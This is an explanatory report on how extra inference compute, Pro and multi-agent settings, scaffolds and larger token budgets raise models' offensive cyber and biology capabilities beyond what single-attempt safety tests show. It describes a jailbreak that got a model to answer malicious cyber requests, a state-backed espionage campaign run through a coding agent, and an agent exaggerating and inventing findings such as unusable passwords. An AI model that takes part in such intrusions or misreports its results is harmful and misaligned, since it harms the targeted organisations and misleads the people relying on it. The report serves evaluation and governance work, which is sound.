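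The Pro setting apparently lifted the model past the experts, but only by a tiny margin. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describe the same test as having 60 questions. That length fits the scores, since 49 correct answers out of 60 is 81.67% and 48 is 80%. Pro therefore beat the baseline by one question. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval around Pro's score runs from about 70% to 89%.

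How OpenAI counts refusals matters more than that one question. Models refuse some questions, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, to avoid underestimating the model's knowledge. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 card that GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model in that family, scored 84.1% by this count and that GPT-5.5 had scored higher. The ordinary GPT-5.5 had therefore also passed 80% by this count, as had the earlier GPT-5.4, with 83.8%. OpenAI does not specify which count it used for Pro's 81.67%. If it counted refusals as correct, Pro scored slightly lower than the ordinary GPT-5.5.

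Another reason not to expect a large difference here is that the ordinary GPT-5.5 result may already include a form of parallel sampling. When OpenAI gave this test to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, it used a metric called cons@32, which presumably takes the most common of 32 answers to each question. If it scored GPT-5.5 the same way, Pro would have had less to add.

The biochemistry results are more informative. The test covers general skills such as predicting the products of chemical reactions, protein structures and the effects of mutations. OpenAI regards these skills as correlated with biological risk but not as contributing to it directly. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%. Moving to the new model added 1.35 percentage points, and switching on Pro added another 6.94, about five times as much. OpenAI gives no margin of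 error or number of questions, so the exact ratio is uncertain. But if the scores are roughly right, the ordinary model's score was a poor guide to Pro's on this test.

OpenAI had decided in advance that a jump of 30% between models would warrant further investigation. It seems to have meant percentage points, because it compared this threshold with GPT-5.5's gain of 1.35 points. Pro's gain of 8.29 points over GPT-5.4 Thinking is also far below 30 points, but it is 27% of the earlier score. Because the earlier model scored 31%, a 30-point gain would require the score to almost double, so quite large improvements would fall below the threshold.

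OpenAI also ran Pro on CVE-Bench, which asks a model to find and exploit known flaws in real web applications without seeing their source code. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro both did slightly better than earlier models. OpenAI scored single attempts because an attacker who succeeds on the first try costs less to run and may escape defences that look for repeated attempts. Single-attempt scoring is a good test for Pro because Pro can make extra attempts at reasoning without any extra contact with the target. OpenAI did not run Pro on a set of professional-level hacking puzzles because the ordinary model's score was already close to the maximum. The puzzles could no longer reveal a gain, so they provided no evidence about Pro.

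None of these results changed the safeguards. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as High in biology and in cybersecurity, so a Pro score slightly above an expert baseline could not trigger further safeguards. The next level, Critical, requires much more. In biology, a model must either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. A multiple-choice test about laboratory work provides little evidence about either ability.

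The same scores would have mattered more for a model without High safeguards. If the ordinary model had been just below the threshold and Pro just above it, relying on the proxy would have led OpenAI to release Pro with weaker protection than its policy called for. The GPT-5.5 results therefore support OpenAI's decision to make exceptions to the rule, although they do not show that it made a mistake.

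### Safe under hostile scaffolding

A commenter on the LessWrong post set out what they took to be OpenAI's reasoning. Anyone with access to the ordinary model, including people with bad intentions, can build a scaffold around it. When OpenAI tests the ordinary model, it should therefore make sure the model would be safe even inside a malicious scaffold. If so, the model is also safe inside OpenAI's own scaffold, and Pro needs no separate tests.

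This is a better argument than saying that the weights are unchanged, because scaffolds can make a model more capable and this argument holds only if the original tests allowed for that. Whether it holds for Pro depends on how hard OpenAI tried to bring out the ordinary model's full capabilities in those tests.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 extensively in cybersecurity. It ran the model sixteen times on each hacking puzzle and reported pass@12, the chance of at least one success in twelve attempts. In simulated attacks on computer networks, GPT-5.5 passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in sixteen trials, and it passed 14 of 15 scenarios. Scores like these should be at least as high as a Pro setting could achieve with the same number of similar attempts, because Pro must also pick out the successful one. To look for flaws in widely used software such as browsers, OpenAI also gave the model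 a research system that could pursue many lines of investigation in parallel for days. GPT-5.5 found credible flaws but did not produce a complete working exploit. OpenAI concluded that the main obstacle was judgement about which leads to pursue, rather than the breadth of the search. This is reasonably good evidence that a few more parallel attempts would not have taken GPT-5.5 to Critical.

The biology tests are less demanding in this respect. In the September 2026 results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI used single attempts for three of its four tests of High capability and the consensus of 32 attempts only for tacit knowledge. A single-attempt score can be reassuring if it is far enough below the threshold. For example, the threshold on a test of correcting errors in published laboratory protocols is 54%, and OpenAI reports 43.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of that family. Adding the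 seven points that Pro gained in biochemistry would raise this to 50.5%, still below the threshold. This check is rough because the gain from parallel attempts varies from test to test. OpenAI could make it more precise by measuring that gain on a few tests in each release.

In the cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what the models can do, and warns that longer runs or different scaffolds might reveal more capability. The tests alone can't show that a model is safe under every hostile scaffold, so the case for judging the risk low must rely partly on safeguards, which have to stop harmful requests however capable the system is.

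The evidence on GPT-5.5's safeguards was mixed. OpenAI reports that its final configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its external testing campaigns. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a jailbreak in six hours of expert work that got GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying that the final version worked.

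An attacker who got past the safeguards could use Pro or build something similar from the ordinary model, so the risk Pro adds is the difference between what the attacker could do with each. As the reader noted, anyone can approximate Pro by asking the ordinary model the same question many times and having a model choose the best response. But OpenAI doesn't give developers the model's full reasoning, so the model choosing the response has less information than OpenAI's own software can use. The reader suggested asking the ordinary model to summarize its reasoning in each answer, which might supply some of what is missing.

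To find out how much Pro adds, testers could give the same dangerous-capability questions to the ordinary model run once, to the ordinary model in a home-made scaffold, and to Pro. If the home-made version does about as well as Pro, Pro adds little but convenience, and tests of the ordinary model in a similar scaffold would cover both. If Pro does much better, OpenAI is selling a capability that attackers could not easily build, and it should test that capability directly. Outsiders could run the experiment on LAB-Bench, if they could afford to, but OpenAI would be better placed to run it on unpublished tests with its safeguards switched off.

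### From Pro to teams of agents

OpenAI's more recent system cards give more information about the effect of inference compute. The GPT-5.6 preview card shows how scores change with reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it answers, while earlier cards usually gave a single score. Readers can now see whether a model is still improving at the highest effort tested. However, these curves show the effect of longer reasoning by one model and may not show the effect of parallel attempts.

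*GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the general release that July, offered GPT-5.6 Sol Pro in ChatGPT and introduced another setting, ultra. Pro uses more computation on one answer, while ultra divides a task among agents that work at the same time, four by default. The tables of results include ultra but have no separate column for Sol Pro.

One of those results comes from SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can demonstrate security flaws in complex software, a skill with obvious potential for misuse. GPT-5.5 scored 45.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 71.2% and Sol with ultra scored 74.3%. Moving to the new model added 25.4 points and turning on ultra added only 3.1, the reverse of the pattern in biochemistry. Tests of the ordinary model would have given a fairly good idea of what ultra could do on this benchmark. The two cases differ in subject, models and kind of setting, so they don't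 show when to expect a large effect. But they make it hard to defend a rule that results for the ordinary model always carry over, or that they never do.

Ultra is also easier to imitate than Pro. OpenAI tells developers they can build similar systems with its multi-agent tools, which makes hostile scaffolding a practical concern. The charts in the announcement show versions with four and sixteen agents, so customers willing to pay for more tokens can go beyond the default.

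In September 2026, OpenAI included parallel agents in its test of whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Its experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a target and standard research tools, and ran it at ultra effort with up to 64 subagents (copies that take on parts of the work). They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas or guidance. OpenAI reports that Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a version of a browser that lacked some of the public release's protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. In a separate test, it found and exploited an unknown flaw in the core of an operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, and strengthened its safeguards.

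This approach largely avoids the need for a proxy in cybersecurity. If OpenAI tests a model with as much parallel computation as its customers can buy and sets the safeguards accordingly, those safeguards also cover weaker settings. But OpenAI reports no comparable run with a single agent, so we can't tell how much the 64 subagents contributed. This hardly matters for choosing Astra's safeguards, but it would matter for a company with a slightly weaker model, which would need to know whether a test with one agent could miss a capability that appears with 64.

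## Scaffolds: measured gains and use in real cyber operations

The 64 subagents that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra were part of a scaffold. People often defend work on scaffolds by arguing that they only bring out ability the model already has. By this reasoning, if Astra can break into a browser with the right software around it, Astra already had that ability, and whoever assessed it should have found it.

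This defence has some merit, since a scaffold is mostly ordinary code that passes messages between a model and its tools, and that code won't find a security flaw unless the model can recognise one. But the defence claims both that the ability comes from the model and that bringing it out therefore adds little risk. Researchers can test the first claim by running one model with and without a scaffold, while the second depends on what attackers could already do before the scaffold existed.

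### Measuring a gain in training compute

It is hard to tell whether a method that adds ten points to a programming test score helps more than one that adds five points to a quiz score. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the method.

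To calculate it, take a model trained with an amount of compute C. Add the method and measure the new, higher score. Then estimate C′, the compute needed to train a model that reaches that score unaided. The gain is

C′ / C

One of their examples is LATS, a scaffold that has a model write code, test it, and explore several approaches as branches of a tree, using earlier failures to decide what to try next. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS did better than GPT-4 with only a few solved examples in its prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 took about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. By that estimate, matching the LATS score without the scaffold would take more than ten times GPT-3.5's training compute, so the gain is more than 10.

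The scaffold used about 80 times as much inference compute on each problem. A developer pays for extra training once, while a scaffold's user pays for the extra compute on every problem. That expense matters a lot to a company answering millions of questions, but much less to an attacker who needs one working exploit.

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues found that most of the methods they surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures cover both methods that change the model's weights, such as fine-tuning, and methods that don't.

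| Method | Further training? | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Inference cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | No | Over 26 on one benchmark, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Prompting for a chain of thought | No | Over 9 on several benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times |
| LATS | No | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 times |
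| Toolformer, trained to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Yes | Over 20 on some benchmarks, none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT, trained to use a web browser | Yes | About 13 on long questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Choosing among 100 solutions with a trained checker | Yes, for the checker | Over 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times |

The "under 1%" figure is the cost of fine-tuning. The inference-only methods need no further training, but all three in the table make each answer several times more expensive. They could still produce large gains, so the finding is evidence that a model's abilities can improve without changes to the model itself.

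The paper by Davidson and colleagues is less useful as a guide to what a scaffold adds today. They took their numbers from other papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. When they repeated the chain-of-thought calculation with somewhat newer models, they found smaller gains. Developers have since trained models to reason at length and use tools by default, so the baseline now includes some of what counted as an enhancement in 2023.

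The unit also cannot be applied in the cases where a scaffold matters most. Davidson and colleagues discuss an agent that connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, searched the web for a procedure, and wrote the instructions for a robot to synthesise several chemicals. A model that only produces text cannot do this however long a developer trains it, so there is no C′ to estimate. It is also unclear what it would mean to say that GPT-4 already had the ability, since it could plan the experiment and write the code, but somebody had to connect the robot.

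### The same model with and without a scaffold

The best early evidence that scaffolds add little comes from 2024, when evaluators tried to improve GPT-4's performance on 195 tasks, mostly in programming, computer administration and question answering. In a simple agent program that let it run commands, a version of GPT-4 that had received only the first stage of training completed 5% of the tasks. OpenAI's later training raised this to 30%, an improvement about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

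The evaluators then improved the scaffold's prompts and added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a scoring model trained on nearly 9,000 human ratings picked one. This work raised the success rate by eight points to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Two well-known open-source agent designs did noticeably worse than the simple program, which suggests that a careless scaffold can easily lower performance.

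The evaluators tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. They had tried only a limited set of techniques, and few of the tasks involved anything dangerous. They also suspected that harder-to-reach abilities might remain in areas OpenAI had not optimised for.

Security may be one of those areas. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, used a benchmark from Meta in which a model must find and exploit memory errors in small programs. Meta's researchers had found that no model did well, and judged that models at that time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. They had given each model a program's source code and required it to reply with a single input that would break the program, without writing any reasoning.

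Glazunov and Brand thought this unrealistically hard, because a human researcher would form a hypothesis, try it and revise it. They built a scaffold called Naptime that gave the model up to 16 steps to reason, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the target program in a debugger. A separate program then checked whether the attack had worked.

On one group of tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 out of 1 when it answered once in Meta's format. With twenty answers, its best score rose to 0.20, and all of these successes were partial ones that earned half marks. Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 0.50 with further attempts. With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 on a single attempt and 1.00 within ten. More sampling in Meta's format would not have revealed this ability, because the model could not fully solve the problems without seeing what its inputs did.

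GPT-3.5 Turbo barely benefited, scoring 0.19 within twenty attempts in Meta's format and 0.21 with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand explain that a model has to chain many tool calls without a mistake, which weaker models rarely manage. The same software made another model excellent, which supports the claim that the ability comes from the model. However, a weak model can be hard to tell from a badly instructed one. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 within twenty attempts, and 0.72 after Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

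These results differ greatly from the eight points in the earlier experiment, but the two comparisons had different baselines. The simple GPT-4 agent could already run commands, read the results and try again, whereas Meta's format allowed none of this. Giving a model a way to act and see what happens seems to produce most of the gain, with further refinements adding much less. Naptime's advantage was smaller on a harder group of tests, where the baseline also used a tool that makes crashes easier to detect. After Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended easy solution, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 without Naptime and 0.55 with it, both within twenty attempts.

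Meta's verdict was a fair description of the scores, but as a guide to misuse it underestimated what anyone with programming skill and an ordinary account could get from GPT-4 Turbo. Glazunov and Brand still described the abilities as rather basic, because every program in the benchmark was small and contained a flaw, whereas real security research consists largely of finding where to look in a large system.

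### ARC-AGI-3 and the missing memory

Scaffolds still make a large difference to the strongest models. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games that come with no instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. The organisation behind it, ARC Prize, tests models in a harness (another word for a scaffold). In the harness's standard version, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. A second version, called the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long histories.

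According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score at any level of reasoning effort was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. At maximum effort the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, and at low effort they were 17.5% and 98.0%. An evaluator who used only the standard harness would therefore have found that Astra needed a lot of reasoning to do moderately well, and missed that it needed hardly any to do much better with a proper memory.

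A few weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness had lowered the score of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. Once the history grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI switched on the two settings that it uses in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

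This is the most convincing example of the "ability was already there" argument. The two settings contain no knowledge about games, and OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view. The low score was like the exam result of a student whose working is erased after each line. ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It now publishes both results because they measure different things.

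Others drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of gap, including The Next Web in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Whether the credit belongs to Astra or to the adapter matters for judging how close OpenAI is to general intelligence. It matters much less for misuse, because any paying developer can use both by turning on the settings, as OpenAI recommends.

The gap has not closed with newer models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported December results in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% with the adapter, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 49.8% to 97.5%. These results are for puzzle games, and there is no reason to expect the same gain on a cyberattack. But network attacks also take many steps, and an agent that forgets what it has already tried would do badly at those too. An evaluator who tests for dangerous abilities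 with a minimal harness could therefore underestimate them and be falsely reassured.

### Inference, systems and asset gain

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, sorts such improvements by source. Inference gain comes from using more computation on an answer. Systems gain comes from what people build around a model, including tools, elaborate prompts and teams of agents. Asset gain comes from combining a model with something few people have, such as classified data, government expertise or a list of undisclosed software flaws.

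The three mix in practice. In their example, an agent that finds vulnerabilities gets its method from the system around the model, then uses extra inference to search widely and try many exploits. Their definition of systems gain also includes fine-tuning for a narrow purpose, so it covers somewhat more than inference-time techniques.

The categories are useful because different people can obtain each kind of gain. Anyone with money can buy inference gain. Systems gain takes skill to produce, though much less to copy, and asset gain is available only to whoever holds the asset. Asset gain also has the least evidence. Goemans and colleagues cite Davidson and colleagues for the possibility that specialised data could be worth a thousandfold increase in training compute. Davidson and colleagues did report a few gains that large, but none involved restricted material. Those gains came from fine-tuning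 on cleaned-up technical text combined with majority voting, or from fine-tuning on human demonstrations and preferences.

Goemans and colleagues concede that most systems built on frontier models "do not advance the capability frontier in a meaningful way". Standard tools and prompting methods are widespread, and they don't change how safe the underlying model is. This strongly supports the low-risk argument, and it comes from people who want governance to look beyond the model. A typical paper on a new scaffold reports a gain of a few benchmark points over the previous scaffold, and an attacker who missed the paper would lose very little.

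They are concerned about the exceptions. They argue that once someone knows the recipe for a scaffold "it proliferates freely", whereas a company can keep a model's weights to itself. The recipe may be only a few prompts and a description of which tools to connect, so reading about it can be enough to reproduce the scaffold.

The ARC-AGI-3 competition gives a harmless example. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), the leading entry at the end of June was a small open-weight model that played each game by writing and running Python code. ARC Prize notes that the method resembles an existing one, the Duke Harness. The prize rewards open-source solutions, so the next team could start from the winner's code. Faisal reports that by December the same group had won the competition with a score of 72.56%, and anyone can download the winning solutions and run them offline.

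"Freely" is still too strong as a general description. GPT-3.5 Turbo achieved almost nothing even with the full Naptime scaffold. Glazunov and Brand also tried to run Mistral's models in Naptime, but left them out because the multi-step set-up did not work reliably through Mistral's interface. Goemans and colleagues themselves say that complicated scaffolds take expertise and inference compute to build and test. Sharing a scaffold's design costs almost nothing, but whoever receives it needs a model good enough to follow it and the money to run it.

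Better models may make published scaffolds less necessary. In a separate test, ARC Prize put Astra in a harness where it could run its own code. For one maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a navigation program, then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. If a model can build its own tools once it can run code, an attacker needs less skill to benefit from it, and it is harder to attribute the attacker's gains to a published scaffold.

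### Big Sleep and the SQLite flaw

Goemans and colleagues give two examples of systems that did advance the frontier of AI capabilities. The first is Big Sleep, which Google Project Zero and Google DeepMind developed as the successor to Naptime. In autumn 2024, it found a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding such a flaw in widely used real-world software. The team reported the flaw in early October, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it had reached an official release.

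People first narrowed the search by collecting recent changes to SQLite's code and discarding the trivial ones. They then asked the agent to look for related problems the developers might have missed. Project Zero chose this approach because attackers often find new flaws that resemble old ones, and because a concrete starting point makes the task less open-ended.

The scaffold let the agent read the code and run SQLite in a debugger. Project Zero had also compiled SQLite with its internal checks switched on, so that it would stop with an error when a check failed. This gave the agent a clear signal of success, which most tasks outside software don't provide.

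Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the ideas. It read one code change, guessed which part of the code might mishandle a query, and tried to trigger the problem by modifying an existing test. The test failed because it relied on an extension missing from this copy of SQLite. The model then searched the code for a built-in feature to use instead, wrote a new query and crashed the program. The flaw it found was slightly different from the one it was looking for, and lay in a function that did not handle a special value other parts of SQLite could legitimately pass to it. The model explained the cause of the crash accurately. The team remarked that the agent seemed to know a lot more about SQLite than they did.

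Google Project Zero didn't report a run of Gemini on SQLite without the tools, so there is no direct measure of what the scaffold contributed, but the Naptime results give an indication. On the tests where GPT-4 Turbo improved so much, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.02 within twenty attempts in Meta's format and 0.99 with Naptime. It seems very likely that the model had the knowledge to find the SQLite flaw but would rarely, if ever, have found it by reading code and answering once.

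On the team's own account, Big Sleep's gain over existing tools in 2024 was small or uncertain. Fuzzers had run on SQLite for years without finding the flaw, but this was partly because one widely used set-up had the relevant feature turned off and another contained an older version of the function. When the team tried a standard fuzzer, it did not find the flaw in 150 hours of processor time, but they thought a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

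That assessment is two years old. Google Cloud has since described a later case in which its threat intelligence group and Big Sleep together identified a critical SQLite flaw that only attackers knew about and were about to use. Google reported the flaw for repair before the attackers could use it. The intelligence about the attackers' plans would count as an asset in the terms of Goemans and colleagues, since a hobbyist with the same agent would not have had it. Both cases helped defenders, but an attacker with a similar agent could find a flaw, keep it secret and use it.

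### The 2025 espionage campaign

In the second example, from mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used Claude Code, its coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002.

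The group had built a framework around Claude Code that divided an operation into smaller jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. The framework tracked what each copy had found and moved the operation from one phase to the next. It also connected Claude to network scanners, password crackers and other tools, nearly all of them standard open-source programs that security testers use. Anthropic concluded that the group's development work went into "integration rather than novel capabilities".

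Claude did most of the work within each phase. It mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords, and sorted stolen data by its likely value. Anthropic estimates Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as moving from scanning to attacking. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator worked for two to ten minutes.

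The framework, the tools and Claude together ran several intrusions at once with very little human labour, which neither the tools nor a person chatting with Claude would have done. The case seems to fit the low-risk argument in other respects, because the framework contained no new hacking technique, the tools were already public, and Claude already had the skills. But for a group that already has capable hackers, labour may well limit how many organisations it can attack. A scaffold that removes this limit increases the harm even if every step was possible before.

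The 80 to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and Anthropic names no victims and publishes no technical traces that outsiders could use to check it. Even if the estimate is accurate, a share of the work is a poor measure of added risk. An ordinary network scanner does nearly all of the scanning in a conventional attack but could not run the attack alone. It would be more useful to compare the attack with what the same group could do using the same tools without Claude, but nobody outside the group can make that comparison.

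Anthropic also reports that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which reduced the labour they saved. Big Sleep had less of this problem because a debugger shows whether a program has crashed. The espionage framework could test an exploit by waiting for a signal from the target, but it had no such test for whether a stolen document was valuable.

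Irregular, an outside company that tests models on offensive security tasks, was more doubtful about full autonomy. It judged in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that publicly available models had become much better at such tasks but still fell short of fully autonomous intrusions. The models struggled in noisy or open-ended environments and relied on people for overall goals, orchestration and correcting errors. This is consistent with Anthropic's description, in which people set the goals and checked the results. But GTG-1002 had largely written the orchestration into software. If orchestration is what models lack, a scaffold that provides it is a significant contribution.

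Irregular's assessment covered an earlier generation of models, and the browser attack that GPT-6 Astra completed without human ideas or guidance has made part of the assessment outdated. But Astra worked on a copy of its target and had the source code, which is easier than attacking a live network whose owner may be watching.

Anthropic suggests that less experienced and less well-funded groups could now mount attacks on this scale. The campaign is weak evidence for that, because the group behind it was well resourced and professionally coordinated. It does show that an attacker was willing and able to build such a framework from public components.

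### Whether latent ability is less dangerous

The low-risk argument is right that an ability nobody knows how to use is less dangerous than one anyone can use by typing a question. This protection can last for some time if building the scaffold takes rare skill. The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo also suggest that a scaffold cannot help a model much if the model can't perform the individual steps, which limits how bad a surprise can be. The scaffold's author can therefore get a fair idea of the worst case by trying it on the strongest model available.

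Calling an ability latent describes where it came from, which doesn't matter to an attacker. Whether an ability counts as latent also depends on the test. Astra's skill at ARC-AGI-3 didn't show up in the standard harness, but any customer who used OpenAI's recommended settings could see it. GPT-4 Turbo's skill at exploiting memory errors didn't show up on Meta's benchmark until two researchers gave the model a debugger.

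Latent ability is worse than new ability in its timing. Developers normally test a new model for safety, and they can add safeguards or delay its release. A new scaffold can suddenly make existing models more capable after those decisions have been made. The provider of a hosted model can still respond, as Anthropic did when it banned the accounts behind the espionage campaign and improved its detection. No provider could have banned the attackers if they had run the same framework on a downloaded open-weight model.

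So the better argument for judging a scaffold low risk is that it adds little to the scaffolds attackers already have. This will often be true, as Goemans and colleagues accept, and researchers can check it if they choose the right baseline. Almost any agent looks alarming compared with a model that must answer in one line. But would-be attackers can now start from a commercial or open-source coding agent that runs commands, reads the errors and tries again, so they have little reason to switch to a new scaffold unless it beats that agent on a security task.

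## UK government cyber tests with larger token budgets

Building a good scaffold takes some work, but anyone who already has an agent can raise its token budget, the most tokens it may read and write on one task, by changing a single number. This looks more harmless than most techniques because it involves no model release or new code. Its effect on misuse risk depends on how much further an attack gets with the extra tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that found the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, has measured this in a series of experiments.

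### Two simulated attacks

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The larger range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network, and the agent's goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps and requires the agent to scan the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move between machines and reverse-engineer programs. The smaller range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

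The agents were simple. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which later reused some of the data, describes a scaffold that let a model reason, run standard hacking tools and read the results. When the record of its work grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary, a technique called context compaction.

With 10 million tokens, the oldest model, GPT-4o, averaged 1.7 steps of the corporate attack, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8. The best single run completed 22 steps. AISI estimates that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, though it has since raised its estimate of the total to 20 hours. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

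Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, "requiring no specific technical sophistication from the operator". That is true of the budget increase, but somebody still has to set up the agent and get it into a network. According to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, some non-technical users may find installing a coding agent daunting, but this barrier is falling quickly, partly because chatbots can help with the installation.

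### Log-linear growth and the 59%

AISI describes the improvement as log-linear, which means that multiplying the budget by a given factor always adds about the same amount to the score. For the corporate range, this can be written as

steps completed = a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

where b is the number of steps gained from a tenfold increase in tokens. Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, 16 steps with 100 million. So b is about 6.2, and each doubling of the budget adds about 1.9 steps. Going from 10 to 20 million tokens buys those 1.9 steps for 10 million extra tokens, while going from 50 to 100 million buys the same improvement for 50 million.

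The 59% must be a relative gain. An absolute gain of 59 percentage points on a 32-step attack would be almost 19 extra steps, but no model in the study averaged more than 16 steps, even with 100 million tokens. A relative gain of 59% on Opus 4.6's 9.8 steps gives 15.6, which fits the 16 steps AISI reported. Ten times as many tokens therefore took the model about six steps further, or just under a fifth of the attack.

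AISI saw no plateau up to 100 million tokens in that study. McFadyen and colleagues later applied a stricter test, which counts a curve as flat if it rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens at the top of the range. By that test, two of five models had levelled off on The Last Ones. The oldest levelled off because it was stuck early in the attack, and the newest because it was already completing most of the steps.

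### Hacking tasks with Irregular

Two ranges are a small sample, but AISI also found a similar pattern on shorter tasks. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular each ran a selection of their own private hacking tasks with unusually large budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (a turn is one round of acting and reading the result).

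A larger token budget used to make little difference, because models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake. Models released from November 2025 onwards could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Each doubling of tokens added roughly the same number of percentage points to their success rates on AISI's tasks, and agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

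The extra 8% matters because an attacker doesn't need a high average, and because these were some of the harder tasks, which are the most likely to affect a judgment about dangerous capability. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. A developer who tested only at 2 million could honestly report that the model nearly always failed, even though a customer could get the higher success rate by using more tokens.

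### How a fixed budget hides ability on long tasks

Agents tend to need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares expert working time with the fewest tokens any agent needed, across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks. The relationship is a power law with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1, so an agent needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens for a task that takes a person ten times as long. There is a lot of variation around this trend, but it implies that a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first, and that an evaluator may mistake an unfinished attempt for an inability to do the task.

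The clearest example is The Last Ones, which no model that AISI tested could complete with a budget below 30 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, was the first to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens, though all ten would have failed with a limit of 10 million.

More attempts at the lower limit would not have helped. Ten attempts with 10 million tokens each use as many tokens as one attempt with 100 million. But if no single attempt can finish the task within 10 million, p in the repeated-attempts formula is zero, and so is the chance of success after any number of attempts. So pass@k scores from short runs can't rule out an ability that needs one long run.

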